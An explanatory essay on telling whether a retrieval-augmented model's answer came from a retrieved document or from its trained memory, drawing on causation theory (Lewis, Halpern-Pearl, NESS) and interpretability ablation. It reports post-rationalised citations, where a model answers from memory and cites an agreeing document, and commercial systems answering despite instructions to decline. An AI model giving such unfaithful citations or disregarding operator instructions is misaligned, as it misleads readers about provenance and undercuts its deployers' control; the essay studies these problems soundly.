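# When a retrieved document and a language model's memory could each have produced the answer

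## An answer that the document and the model's memory could each supply

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a language model with a search system. When a user asks a question, the search system finds documents that look relevant and adds their text to the model's prompt, and the model answers using both the question and the documents. Chat assistants that search the web work this way, as do company chatbots that answer from internal manuals. RAG is useful because what a model learned in training may be out of date or too thin for a specialist question, and retraining is expensive.

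The model can still draw on what it learned in training and holds in its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) call this parametric memory in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) points to studies in which models ignored retrieved text that conflicted with their memory. An answer is harder to trace to its source when the memory and the text agree.

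In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied citations using a prompt that contains one short document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and a question asking for the capital of Uganda. The model answers "Kampala", and it gives the same answer when the document is deleted. These two results don't show whether the original answer came from the document or from memory.

In an open-book run, the model answers a question with the document in its prompt, and in a closed-book run it answers the same question without the document. Closed-book runs are the usual way to find out whether a fact is in the model's memory, since nobody can simply look it up in the weights.

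### Four runs, one of them in dispute

Whether the document has the fact and whether memory has it are separate matters, so there are four possible situations. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, define them formally. Memory has the answer if the model gets the question right with an empty context. The retrieved passages have it if at least one of them contains the correct answer. For the Uganda question the four situations look like this:

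| Document | Memory | Expected answer | Source of a correct answer | Can a prompt alone set this up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the fact | has the fact | "Kampala" | in dispute | yes: the open-book run |
| has the fact | lacks the fact | "Kampala" | the document | no |
| lacks the fact, or is absent | has the fact | "Kampala" | memory | yes: the closed-book run |
| lacks the fact, or is absent | lacks the fact | "I don't know" | neither (a lucky guess) | no |

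The expected answers are less settled than they look in the table. When only the model's memory contains the fact, Sun and colleagues want the model to give the correct answer. Van Dort and Heuss also prompt the model to answer, but without a citation. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) count even a correct answer from memory as a violation, because the buyer of a document-answering product expects it to answer from the documents or not at all. Each position seems reasonable for a different kind of product.

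Models also do not always follow the pattern in the table. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding an irrelevant passage made models drop an answer they gave closed-book in over 60% of cases. A page about medieval poetry might therefore stop the model from answering "Kampala" when asked for the capital of Uganda.

Guesses aside, when only one source has the fact, a correct answer must have come from that source. The origin is in doubt only when both have it, which is common. When Sun and colleagues sorted test questions for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, both sources had the answer for 3,229 of 11,313 questions in TriviaQA (29%) and for 442 of 3,610 in Natural Questions (12%). Larger models hold more facts in memory. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026)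 gave GPT-5 three question sets designed to test reasoning over supporting documents, but withheld the documents. It answered 50% of the questions in HotpotQA, 63% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 75% in QASC. If the documents were supplied, both sources would have the answers to all of those questions. Liu and colleagues expect the share to grow as the contents of old benchmarks enter new training data.

Which facts belong in this cell depends on how one tests memory. Sun and colleagues sample several closed-book answers and require the share of correct ones to pass a threshold. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, try three prompt formats and count a fact as known if any of them elicits it. A fact the model recalls only some of the time could pass Brink's test and fail Sun's, though Kampala would presumably pass both.

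### The run that no prompt can produce

To compare the two sources properly, one would want to see each of them work alone. The closed-book run shows memory working alone. Its counterpart is a run with the document and without the memory, and changing the prompt does not produce it. (The situation where neither has the fact needs the same missing memory, but it would reveal little about Kampala.)

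An obvious approach is to instruct the model to answer only from the document. To test commercial RAG systems, do Rosario and colleagues gave them 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents, three times each. Two of the systems, from OpenAI and Google, had instructions to rely on the documents and to decline otherwise. OpenAI's system answered anyway in 22% of the trials and Google's in 98%. Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were factually correct, which is hard to explain without memory. The question set is small, and the researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose own product was the third system in the comparison. But the study only has to support a modest conclusion here, that an instruction may change which questions a model answers but does not change its weights.

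Another approach is to replace the people, places and other entities in existing questions and documents with new ones that the model is unlikely to have seen. When Liu and colleagues did this, GPT-5's closed-book accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 50% to 1.4%, so the documents could still supply the answers but the model's memory rarely could. However, the new questions test different facts from the original ones. A model that can read the capital of an invented country from a document can probably do the same for Uganda, but this test doesn't establish that.

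On harder questions, a document that contains the answer may not be enough for the model to find it without help from memory. With the supporting documents in the prompt, GPT-5 correctly answered about 84% of the original HotpotQA questions but only 43% of the altered ones. Some of that gap may reflect flaws in the machine-written replacements, and some is plausibly because memory had helped the model answer the original questions even when it had the documents.

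The remaining option is to change the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for deleting knowledge from trained models, explains that this is difficult because individual facts are not stored in separate places in the weights, and removing one can disturb unrelated ones. Deleting Kampala may also remove other things, perhaps including some of what the model needs to read the document. One could instead prevent the memory from forming. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text whose named entities had been anonymised. These models still learned some facts through descriptive phrases and names that the anonymising software missed. A model with a different training history also provides only indirect evidence about the original.

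### Supporting an answer and causing it

Much of the confusion about where answers come from arises because researchers use "attribution" for two different things. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused the model to produce it.

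Whether a source corroborates an answer does not depend on which model gave it. The one-line document corroborates "Kampala", and so does any decent atlas, including one that no model has processed. Contribution, however, is relative to a particular model. Worledge and colleagues first defined it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. In an appendix they extended the definition to text in the prompt, by comparing the model's output with what it would have been without that text.

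Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, studied attribution to the prompt and pointed out that what supports an answer and what caused it can differ when a model misreads something. Suppose the document mentions that Entebbe was the seat of government under British rule, and the model answers "Entebbe". Nothing in the document supports that answer, yet the sentence about Entebbe caused it. When the model answers "Kampala", the document fully supports the answer, but the cause is unclear. The simplest causal check, the but-for test, is whether the answer would have changed without the document. Here it would not have, even if the model copied the word from the page.

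The same ambiguity affects citations. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim. For the citation to be faithful, the document must also have been retrieved and have had a causal effect on the claim. Faithfulness is therefore stricter than contribution alone. A citation of the misread Entebbe sentence would not be faithful, because the sentence contributed to the claim but does not support it.

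They illustrate this with a figure about the capital of Germany. In three of its four panels, both the model's memory and the retrieved documents give Berlin as the capital.

- In the faithful case, the model takes "Berlin" from the document and cites that document.
- In the correct but unfaithful case, the model takes "Berlin" from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree.
- In another panel, the citation points to related text that played a part in the answer but does not contain the claim.
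- In the last panel, the retrieved text gives Bonn as the capital, and the model answers "Berlin" with a citation that does not support it.

A careful reader could catch the last two by opening the cited document. That check can't distinguish the faithful case from the correct but unfaithful one, because the question, documents, answer and citation are identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the unfaithful pattern post-rationalisation. Experiments in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) suggest that it occurs in roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions.

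### Available and used

Both pairs of terms rest on a simpler distinction between sources that are available and sources that are used. A source is available if it could produce the answer, and used if it took part in producing the answer in the run in question. In the Kampala example, both sources are available, since the document contains the fact and the closed-book run shows that the model can supply it from memory. This doesn't show that the model used either source in the open-book run.

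People mistake evidence that a source was available for evidence that the model used it. The developer of a RAG system makes this mistake when they conclude that an answer is grounded in a document because the document was in the prompt. A sceptic makes the same mistake when they conclude that the document did nothing because the answer was already in the model's memory.

This mistake is also hard to avoid in research. Brink and colleagues wanted examples with a known source to train a classifier that tells document answers from memory answers, so they excluded cases where both sources could supply the answer. They removed a name from the passage if the model could recall it, and left it in only if the model had failed to. When in doubt, they preferred to lose an example rather than include one that could draw on both sources. This gives clean labels, but none for cases like Kampala.

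Abbas, Zia and Windridge acknowledge the same difficulty in *Cited but Unused* (November 2026). They built a detector for answers that come from memory and concluded that it measures what was in the model's memory rather than what the model used to answer. They write that separating the two "remains the open problem".

### Who needs to know

For a single question about Uganda, it mostly doesn't matter whether a correct answer came from the document or from the model's memory, as long as the document supports it. The people who do care have different reasons, and they don't all want to know the same fact.

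The origin of an answer matters to readers because the citation marker is, in Khan and Bhuyan's words, "a promise about provenance", meaning that it leads to where the sentence came from. Abbas and colleagues go further and argue that a passage which agrees with a claim it did not produce lacks confirmatory power. That seems too strong, because a reader who opens the document and finds the capital of Uganda there has confirmed the claim, however the model arrived at it. The harm falls on readers who do not open the document or could not judge it if they did, and there are many of them in law and medicine. They trust the answer because they trust the source, but if the answer came from memory, they are relying on whatever was in the training data.

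Someone who maintains the document collection needs to know whether the model's answer will change when a document is edited, for example because Uganda has moved its capital. A faithful citation reflects how the model produced one past answer, but it doesn't guarantee that future answers will follow the edit. Wallat and colleagues require only that, after such an edit, the model either gives a different statement or reaches the old one in a different way, for instance by falling back on memory. The model could therefore have taken "Kampala" from the old document yesterday and still produce it from memory tomorrow, when the prompt names another city.

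Knowing whether a wrong answer came from a document or from the model's memory helps an engineer decide what to repair. Brink and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which was liable after its chatbot gave a customer false information about claiming a bereavement fare. If a chatbot takes such a rule from an outdated policy page, the company should fix the page. If the rule comes from memory, every page may already be correct, and the company has to change the prompt or the model. Do Rosario and colleagues sort failures in a similar way. They blame retrieval when the answer is missing from the retrieved text, and generation when the answer is there but the model does not use it. In pilot runs of their own product, a third of the failures were refusals to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer.

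However, their procedure only examines responses that lost points. It skips a correct "Kampala" when the right document was retrieved, so if the answer came from memory, an engineer may not find out until the document changes and the answer stays the same.

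## Would the answer have changed? The counterfactual test

David Hume stated the idea behind the but-for test in 1748 ("if the first object had not been, the second never had existed") but did little to develop it. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on it in *Causation* (1973). In his theory, an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* when two conditions hold: *e* would happen if *c* did, and *e* would not happen if *c* did not. If both events have happened, the first condition holds automatically, so only the second, which is the but-for test, needs checking.

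To work out what would have happened without *c*, Lewis considers situations in which *c* is absent and everything else stays as close as possible to what really happened. Philosophers usually have to imagine such a situation, but with a language model, a closed-book run easily produces one, at least when *c* is the document. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives this ease as a reason to keep using counterfactual tests on neural networks despite the tests' faults.

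Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, writes the test in a form that suits systems of equations. X is a but-for cause of a result if the result holds and setting X to some other value would stop it from holding. Dyrkolbotn finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong when it identifies a cause, but the test misses some causes.

### The Kampala case as an equation

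Let D be 1 if the one-line document about Uganda is in the prompt, W be 1 if the model's weights hold the fact, and A be 1 if the model answers "Kampala". Each is 0 otherwise. Either source is enough for the model to give this answer, so A = D or W, which is 0 only when D and W are both 0.

| Run | D | W | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-book run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Document removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
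| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the document or only the memory is removed, the model can still get the answer from the other source. The answer changes only when both are removed, so under the but-for test the pair is a cause but neither source is one on its own. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, defines redundant causation by this pattern. He adds that even if neither source counts as a cause, the larger event made up of both does.

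The equation is a hypothesis about the model. Prompts can produce only the first two rows. The third assumes that the model could read "Kampala" from the page even if it had no memory of Uganda's capital. If it could not, A would equal W, and the memory would pass the test on its own.

Joint causation has a different equation, A = D and W. Suppose a staff memo says that Ms Okello has moved to the Uganda office, and someone asks for the capital of the country where she works. The memo supplies the country and the model's memory supplies the capital. The model can't answer if either is missing, so both count as causes under the test.

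In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane and Julie each poison Bob, and he dies. If each gave him half a lethal dose, he would have lived if either had given him nothing, so by the counterfactual test, both women caused his death. If each gave him a full dose, he would have died without the other's, so by the same test, neither did, although Dyrkolbotn considers it plain that both did. Similarly, when a company gives its chatbot a new model with a better memory, a document that passed the test with the old model can fail it with the new one, because the new model could have answered from memory. This can happen even if both models read the document in exactly the same way.

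### Two rocks and one bottle

An example from the philosopher Ned Hall illustrates the two kinds of redundant causation, overdetermination and preemption. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In Mueller's version, the rocks hit together and the bottle shatters. This is overdetermination, since both causes act and neither blocks the other. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. This is preemption, since Billy's rock was only a backup.

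Both versions have the same equation, in which the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws. Under the but-for test, neither throw is a cause in either version, which is clearly wrong for the second.

In the open-book run about Uganda, the model could have arrived at "Kampala" in at least three ways. The page and the model's memory might both have contributed. The model might have copied the word from the page, though it would have recalled the answer if the page had been missing. Or it might have recalled the word without using the page. All three fit A = D or W and give the same four rows in the table, so the rows show that both sources were available but not which of them the model used.

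In 1973, Lewis handled some cases of preemption by looking for a chain of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two assassins. A shoots a dictator, and B, who was ready to shoot, holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, since B would have fired instead. But it does depend on A's bullet in mid-air, because by then B has given up, and the bullet depends on A's taking aim. Lewis counts whatever begins such a chain as a cause. The same reasoning could identify the document as a cause of the model's answer. If at some point the model is carrying a word copied from the document and has already suppressed its own recall, the answer depends on that internal state, and the state depends on the document.

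Chains of dependence don't help with Suzy, because Billy's rock is still on its way when hers lands, so the shattering doesn't depend on her rock at any point in its flight. A one-word answer from a language model may avoid this difficulty. The model runs through all its layers before it outputs the word, so neither source can reach the output early, and any blocking would have to happen within those layers. One would have to look inside the model to find it, because comparing prompts with answers is not enough.

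### Redundant causes in neural networks

Researchers who study the insides of language models rely on the same test. They ablate a component, meaning they remove it or overwrite its value, and count it as a cause if the output changes. Mueller argues that this test systematically misses redundant causes. For example, one neuron might detect geographical terms and another political terms, with both feeding a third that predicts country names. If either input alone brings the third neuron close to its maximum activation, removing the other has little effect. A researcher who ablates the two inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

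Such redundancy seems to be common. Mueller points out that engineers can prune a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will miss those kinds more often, so the missed causes would not be a random sample.

Mueller regards preemption as the easier problem, because ablation would find the acting component first and its backup afterwards. That seems right only when the backup performs worse. If the backup takes over completely, as in A = D or W, ablating the acting component doesn't change the answer either, so the search doesn't find even the first component.

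Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown strict overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had already found backup components, which are cases of preemption. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, and removing any one of them then makes a measurable difference.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections inside a model into AND, OR and ADDER gates, depending on whether a component needs all of its inputs, needs any one of them, or sums them. They argue that removal tests cannot recover a complete OR gate and report that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function. An OR gate is by definition a case of redundant causation, but this includes both overdetermination and preemption, so finding an OR gate does not show that both paths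 were acting.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model built partly from logical operations. Ablating a single unit that distinguished function words from content words had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information). Ablating a whole block of units did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The paper attributes the small single-unit effect to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had spread each feature over many units. This looks much like overdetermination, though in an unusual model and for a grammatical feature. Neither study tested a retrieved document against a remembered fact.

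### Measuring how much the answer changes

One reply to the problem is to ask how much the document affected the answer, rather than whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might output next, and a document can raise the probability of "Kampala" without changing which answer is most probable. Lewis made a similar move in the 1986 postscripts, where *c* is a cause of *e* if *e* would have been much less probable without *c*. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), a long version of a paper from 2000, Lewis makes causation partly a matter of degree, based on how far changes to *c* would change whether, when and how *e* happens.

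Grading works well if both sources affect the answer and their effects add. A useful scale here is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Kampala" to the probability of any other answer. Suppose the log-odds are −2 with neither source and each source adds 5. The probability is then 0.12 with neither source, 0.953 with one and 0.9997 with both. Deleting the document lowers the probability by less than 0.05, but it lowers the log-odds by the full 5, as it would if the model had no memory of the fact.

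Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.95 with the document and 0.93 without it, so the document's effect is 0.02. For a fact the model doesn't know, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.05, an effect of 0.90. The first effect is still small in log-odds, at about 0.36 against 5.9 for the unknown fact. It also fails to meet Lewis's standard, because Lewis uses "much less" to mean less by a large factor, such as a fall from 10% to 1%, and 0.95 is only about 1.02 times 0.93.

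The bigger problem is that the 0.02 measures the document's effect relative to what the model would have recalled without it. A model could produce these figures by copying "Kampala" from the page, when it would otherwise have recalled the word with probability 0.93. It could also produce them by recalling the word and assigning it slightly more probability because the page gives the same answer. An attribution score based on deletion would be close to zero in both cases.

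If any effect above zero counted, far too much would pass the test. In one of Lewis's examples, a man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The food slows the poison, so the dinner slightly changes when and how he dies, yet in most contexts it would be odd to call it a cause of his death. Prompts contain many such minor influences. Adding a greeting or rewording the question, for example, might well shift a probability by 0.02.

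A source can even lower the probability of the answer it supplies. Lewis imagines a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which happens to work. Throwing the switch causes the effect even though it made the effect less likely. Similarly, a model might read a badly scanned page when recall would have been more reliable. The probability of "Kampala" could then be 0.93 with the page and 0.95 without it, although the page supplied the answer.

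The reverse can also happen. Lewis describes two terrorists who plant unreliable bombs on two flights. One bomb goes off, and a newspaper prints a headline that would have been the same for either flight. The other bomb made the headline more likely but didn't cause it. Similarly, if a model uses a page in some runs and not in others, the page can raise the overall probability of "Kampala" without contributing to the answer in a particular run.

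Lewis's later theory also allows one to alter a cause instead of deleting it. For example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance, as they would have on either order alone. Because they obey the higher rank, only a different order from the major would have changed what they did. Under this theory, the major's order is therefore the cause. The equivalent test for a document is to edit it so that it names another city.

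Simon Keller's objection, which Lewis reports, also applies here. Suppose a sergeant and a major both shout "Retreat!", and the soldiers obey the sergeant because he is better placed to spot danger. If he had shouted anything else, they would have obeyed the major and still retreated. The sergeant's order caused the retreat, even though changing it would have had no effect. A model might likewise take "Kampala" from a page that matches its memory but ignore a page that gives "Gulu" instead. Lewis replies that one can vary the sergeant's order while holding fixed the soldiers' decision to trust him. A thought experiment can stipulate this, but editing a prompt does not hold fixed whether the model relies on the page.

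### Removing or adding sources in combination

Another reply is to intervene on several sources at once. With two sources this takes only the four runs in the table, but the number doubles with each further source, so memory and five retrieved documents would need 64. Mueller considers testing every combination of components inside a network intractable and suggests searching step by step instead.

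Even a complete search would not settle the Kampala case. It would show that removing both the document and the memory would change the answer, but not that each contributed to it. Similarly, Suzy's and Billy's throws pass the test as a pair even when Billy's rock hits nothing.

Mueller recommends adding a component where it was inactive as well as removing it where it was active. Chen and colleagues argue that tests of this kind, which restore normal values to a disrupted run, can recover complete OR gates. In the Kampala case, the test would start with neither source, and adding either the document or the memory would produce the right answer. This shows only that each source is available. By the same standard, Billy would count as having broken the bottle, since his throw would have been enough if Suzy had stayed at home. Addition therefore finds too many causes, whereas removal finds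 too few. The Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual cause are meant to improve on both by repeating the but-for test with chosen parts of the system held fixed.

### Accepting that neither source is a cause

One could also accept the result and say that neither the document nor the memory caused the answer. This may be good enough for the person who maintains the documents, who can use the but-for test to learn that deleting the page would not stop the model from answering "Kampala".

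As a claim about where the answer came from, it is harder to defend. Lewis leaves open whether both candidates in a symmetrical case are causes or neither is. If neither is, the combination can still be called a cause. But in his postscripts he gives an argument for counting both, based on work by the philosopher Martin Bunzl. Bunzl noticed that stock examples of overdetermination, on close inspection, very often contain an intermediate event that needed both causes. Lewis illustrates this with two neurons that stimulate a third. Together they make it fire vigorously, while either alone would have made it fire feebly. The vigorous firing depends on both neurons, and the final effect depends on the vigorous firing, so each neuron is a cause of the final effect.

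If the document and the memory together produce a stronger internal signal for "Kampala" than either would alone, then both are causes by the same argument. This holds only if a strong signal and a weak one are different events, and Lewis admits that questions about whether two events are different may have no right answer.

In the preemption case, by contrast, Suzy's rock clearly broke the bottle. Likewise, if the model copied "Kampala" from the page and its memory played no part, the page was the source, whatever the model would have answered without it. The but-for test returns "neither" for both preemption and overdetermination, so anyone who always accepts that result will sometimes deny that a document was the source of an answer the model copied from it.

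## Definitions of actual cause applied to document and memory

An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, such as the answer "Kampala" in one open-book run, rather than of a general tendency. The most influential formal definition comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares these two versions with a third.

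### Structural equations

The definition uses structural equations such as A = D or W, where D stands for the document, W for the memory and A for the answer "Kampala". These equations work in one direction only. Removing a document can change the answer, but forcing the model to output "Kampala" doesn't put a document in its prompt. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program, which copies a value from the right-hand side to the left.

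A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and the equations that connect them. Variables that get their values from outside the causal model are exogenous, and a context assigns a value to each of them. In the Kampala case, the context determines whether the page is in the prompt and whether the memory has the fact. The equations then determine the remaining variables (here D, W and A), which are called endogenous and are the only ones that can be causes.

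Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Halpern writes this with an arrow, so [D ← 0] A = 1, which describes the closed-book run, means that A would be 1 if someone set D to 0.

### Three versions of one definition

Suppose the question is whether X = x caused an effect φ, such as A = 1. There are three conditions.

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
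- AC2: φ would not have happened if X had had a different value, under some permitted setting of the other variables.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller set of variables satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The versions differ only in AC2. Let H be the variables held fixed and h the values they are held at. (Halpern calls this set W, but W already stands for memory.) Let Z be all the other variables, including X, let z be their actual values, and let x′ be an alternative value for X. The sign ¬ means "not".

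| Version | AC2 |
|---|---|
| Original (2001) | (a) [X ← x′, H ← h] ¬φ, and (b) [X ← x, H ← h, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of Z |
| Updated (2005) | (a) as in the original, and (b) [X ← x, H′ ← h, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset H′ of H and every subset Z′ of Z |
| Modified (2015) | [X ← x′, H ← h] ¬φ, where h must be the actual values of H |

The original version lets one imagine changes elsewhere in the system before testing X. Part (a) is the but-for test under those imagined conditions. Part (b) checks that X = x is still enough for the effect under those conditions, even if other variables return to their actual values. The modified version only lets one freeze H at its values from the actual run, which makes part (b) unnecessary.

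Under the original version, we test the document by putting W in H and setting it to 0. A is then 1 if the document is present and 0 if it is absent, so D = 1 is a cause. The same test with the two sources swapped shows that W = 1 is also a cause. The updated version gives the same results, because the model still answers "Kampala" if W is set back to 1.

Under the modified version, one may hold W only at its actual value of 1, and then A is 1 whatever D is. The document alone is therefore not a cause, and neither is the memory. But setting both D and W to 0 makes A equal 0, and changing only one of them does not, so the pair is a cause. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause", and thinks this phrase often fits what people ordinarily mean by a cause. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two.

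In Halpern's own example, lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a match in a forest. If either is enough to burn the forest down, the equation has the same form as A = D or W, and the verdicts are the same. If the fire needs both, the equation has the form A = D and W, as it did for the staff memo about Ms Okello. Each source then passes the but-for test, and anything that passes it is a cause under all three versions.

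Of the three versions, only the modified one thus distinguishes these two fires, making the lightning a cause of one and only part of a cause of the other. Halpern sees merit in each approach. For provenance, the distinction seems useful because losing one source breaks an answer that needed both, but not an answer that either source could have produced alone.

The original version can also count retrieving a page as a cause of the answer when the model never saw the page, which would matter to anyone reading retrieval logs. Suppose the search system retrieves the page about Uganda, but the software drops it because the prompt is full, and the model answers from memory. Let R be 1 if the system retrieved the page and K be 1 if the software kept it. Then A = (R and K) or W, with R = 1, K = 0 and W = 1. The original version counts retrieving the page as a cause because it lets us suppose that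 the software kept the page and the memory was empty. The updated version rules this out because, if the memory is empty and K goes back to 0, the model has no source left and part (b) fails. Hopkins and Pearl found the fault in 2003 with an example that has the same equation, in which one person loads a gun that nobody fires and another gun kills the prisoner.

### Variables for reading and recall

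With only D, W and A, the document and the memory play symmetrical roles, so no definition can prefer one of them. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) explains that a causal model needs a variable whose value depends on which potential cause acted in order to handle preemption. For Suzy and Billy, Halpern and Pearl added variables for whose rock hits the bottle. For the Kampala question, let DR be 1 if the language model reads the answer out of the document, and let WR be 1 if it recalls the answer from its weights. Then A = DR or WR. One source can preempt the other in two ways.

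- The document preempts the memory if DR = D and WR = (W and not DR). The language model reads the page whenever there is one, and reading suppresses recall.
- The memory preempts the document if WR = W and DR = (D and not WR). The language model recalls the fact whenever it can, and uses the page only when recall fails.

When both sources are available and the document preempts the memory, DR = 1 and WR = 0. Under the modified version, we can test the document by holding WR at its actual value of 0 and setting D to 0. DR then becomes 0 and WR stays at 0, so A becomes 0. The document is therefore a cause by itself.

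Setting W to 0 tests whether the memory is a cause. No other variable changes, so holding any of them at its actual value makes no difference, and A stays at 1. The memory is therefore not a cause. It isn't part of one either, because the document is enough without it and AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts.

Halpern calls the variables in H, their values and the alternative value of X, taken together, a "witness" to X being a cause. The witness for the document is ({WR}, 0, 0), which means holding WR at 0 and changing D to 0. If the memory preempts the document instead, the witness for the memory is ({DR}, 0, 0), which means holding DR at 0 and changing W to 0, and the document is not a cause. The original and updated versions of the definition give the same results in both cases.

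The witness for the document describes a strange run in which the page is missing and the language model has the fact in memory but doesn't recall it. Deleting the page alone would not produce this run, because the model would then recall the fact. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the equivalent case for Suzy and Billy, in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy, a perfect shot, somehow misses. They suggest that one might reasonably refuse to consider it. There is less reason to refuse with a neural network, since one could in principle delete the page and block recall inside the network in the same run.

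### Three structures with the same inputs and outputs

In overdetermination, DR = D and WR = W, so A = D or W. If the document preempts the memory, substitution gives A = D or (W and not D). If the memory preempts the document, it gives A = W or (D and not W). Both expressions are equivalent to D or W.

| Sources available | DR, WR in overdetermination | DR, WR if the document preempts | DR, WR if the memory preempts | A in all three |
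|---|---|---|---|---|
| document and memory | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| memory only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| document only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The last column is the same for all three structures. Adding or removing a source only moves the system from one row to another, so no test that does this and looks at the answer can tell the structures apart, even if it is repeated. A complete record of what happens inside the language model during a closed-book run wouldn't help either, because the structures' internal values differ only when both sources are available.

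Measuring the output more finely may not help either. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* describes a variant, suggested by Steve Yablo, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with a computer and an engine. If Suzy's throw had differed at all, the Smart Rock would have broken the bottle at exactly the same moment and in exactly the same way. Suzy's throw still breaks the bottle, although it makes no difference even to the details. Similarly, if a model's memory would have given "Kampala" exactly the same probability as the page did, deleting the page would not change the output. An exact match is unlikely in practice, but the example shows that removing a cause need not measurably change the result.

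Dyrkolbotn proposes a default rule, the "principle of presumption", under which we may treat a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that something preempted it. Without such evidence, both the document and the memory would count as contributing. The rule is plausible for two doses of poison, which are both in the victim's body, but less so for a language model, which can have a page in its prompt and not use it. Under the rule, we would infer that the model used a source just because the source was available.

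### Necessary elements of a sufficient set

Legal scholars have an alternative to the but-for test, the NESS test, which is short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright developed it in 1985 from work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the effect, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

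In the plain Kampala model, D = 1 is sufficient for the answer by itself. Removing it leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient, so the document is a cause. The memory is a cause for the same reason. Each only has to be necessary for the sufficiency of its own set, so it doesn't matter that another sufficient set exists. Wright and Puppe, in *Causation: Linguistic, Philosophical, Legal and Economic*, call this requirement weak necessity, in contrast to the strong necessity of the but-for test.

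Preemption is harder for NESS. In one of Wright's examples, Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison works. The poison and the drinking still look sufficient for death. Wright answers that the set must also include the condition that Victoria was alive when the poison took effect. In the 2008 paper, Halpern objects that the set without this condition is just as sufficient, since Victoria dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to act.

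Halpern fixes this by requiring strong sufficiency, meaning that the set must remain sufficient when we add any other facts that were true at the time. If the document preempts the memory, W = 1 fails this requirement, because having the answer in memory no longer guarantees that the model gives it once we add the true fact that WR = 0.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) applies NESS one step at a time and looks for a chain from cause to effect. If the document preempts the memory, D = 1 causes DR = 1, which causes A = 1. There is no such chain from the memory, because no recall takes place.

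In closed-book runs, this approach oddly counts the document's absence as a cause of "Kampala". With the same equations and no document, D = 0 causes DR = 0, which (together with W = 1) causes WR = 1, which causes A = 1. Beckers finds the equivalent verdict about Suzy unacceptable and adds a counterfactual condition. A value of X is a cause only if some other value would not have led to the effect along the same path or part of it. If the document had been present, it would have led to "Kampala" through DR, which is part of the same path, so its absence is no longer a cause. In the open-book run, the document is still a cause, because without it the answer would have come by a different path, through WR.

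### Degrees of responsibility

Under all of these definitions, something either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for anything that isn't a cause and 1/(k + 1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the effect depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before a given vote for the winner is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has degree 1.

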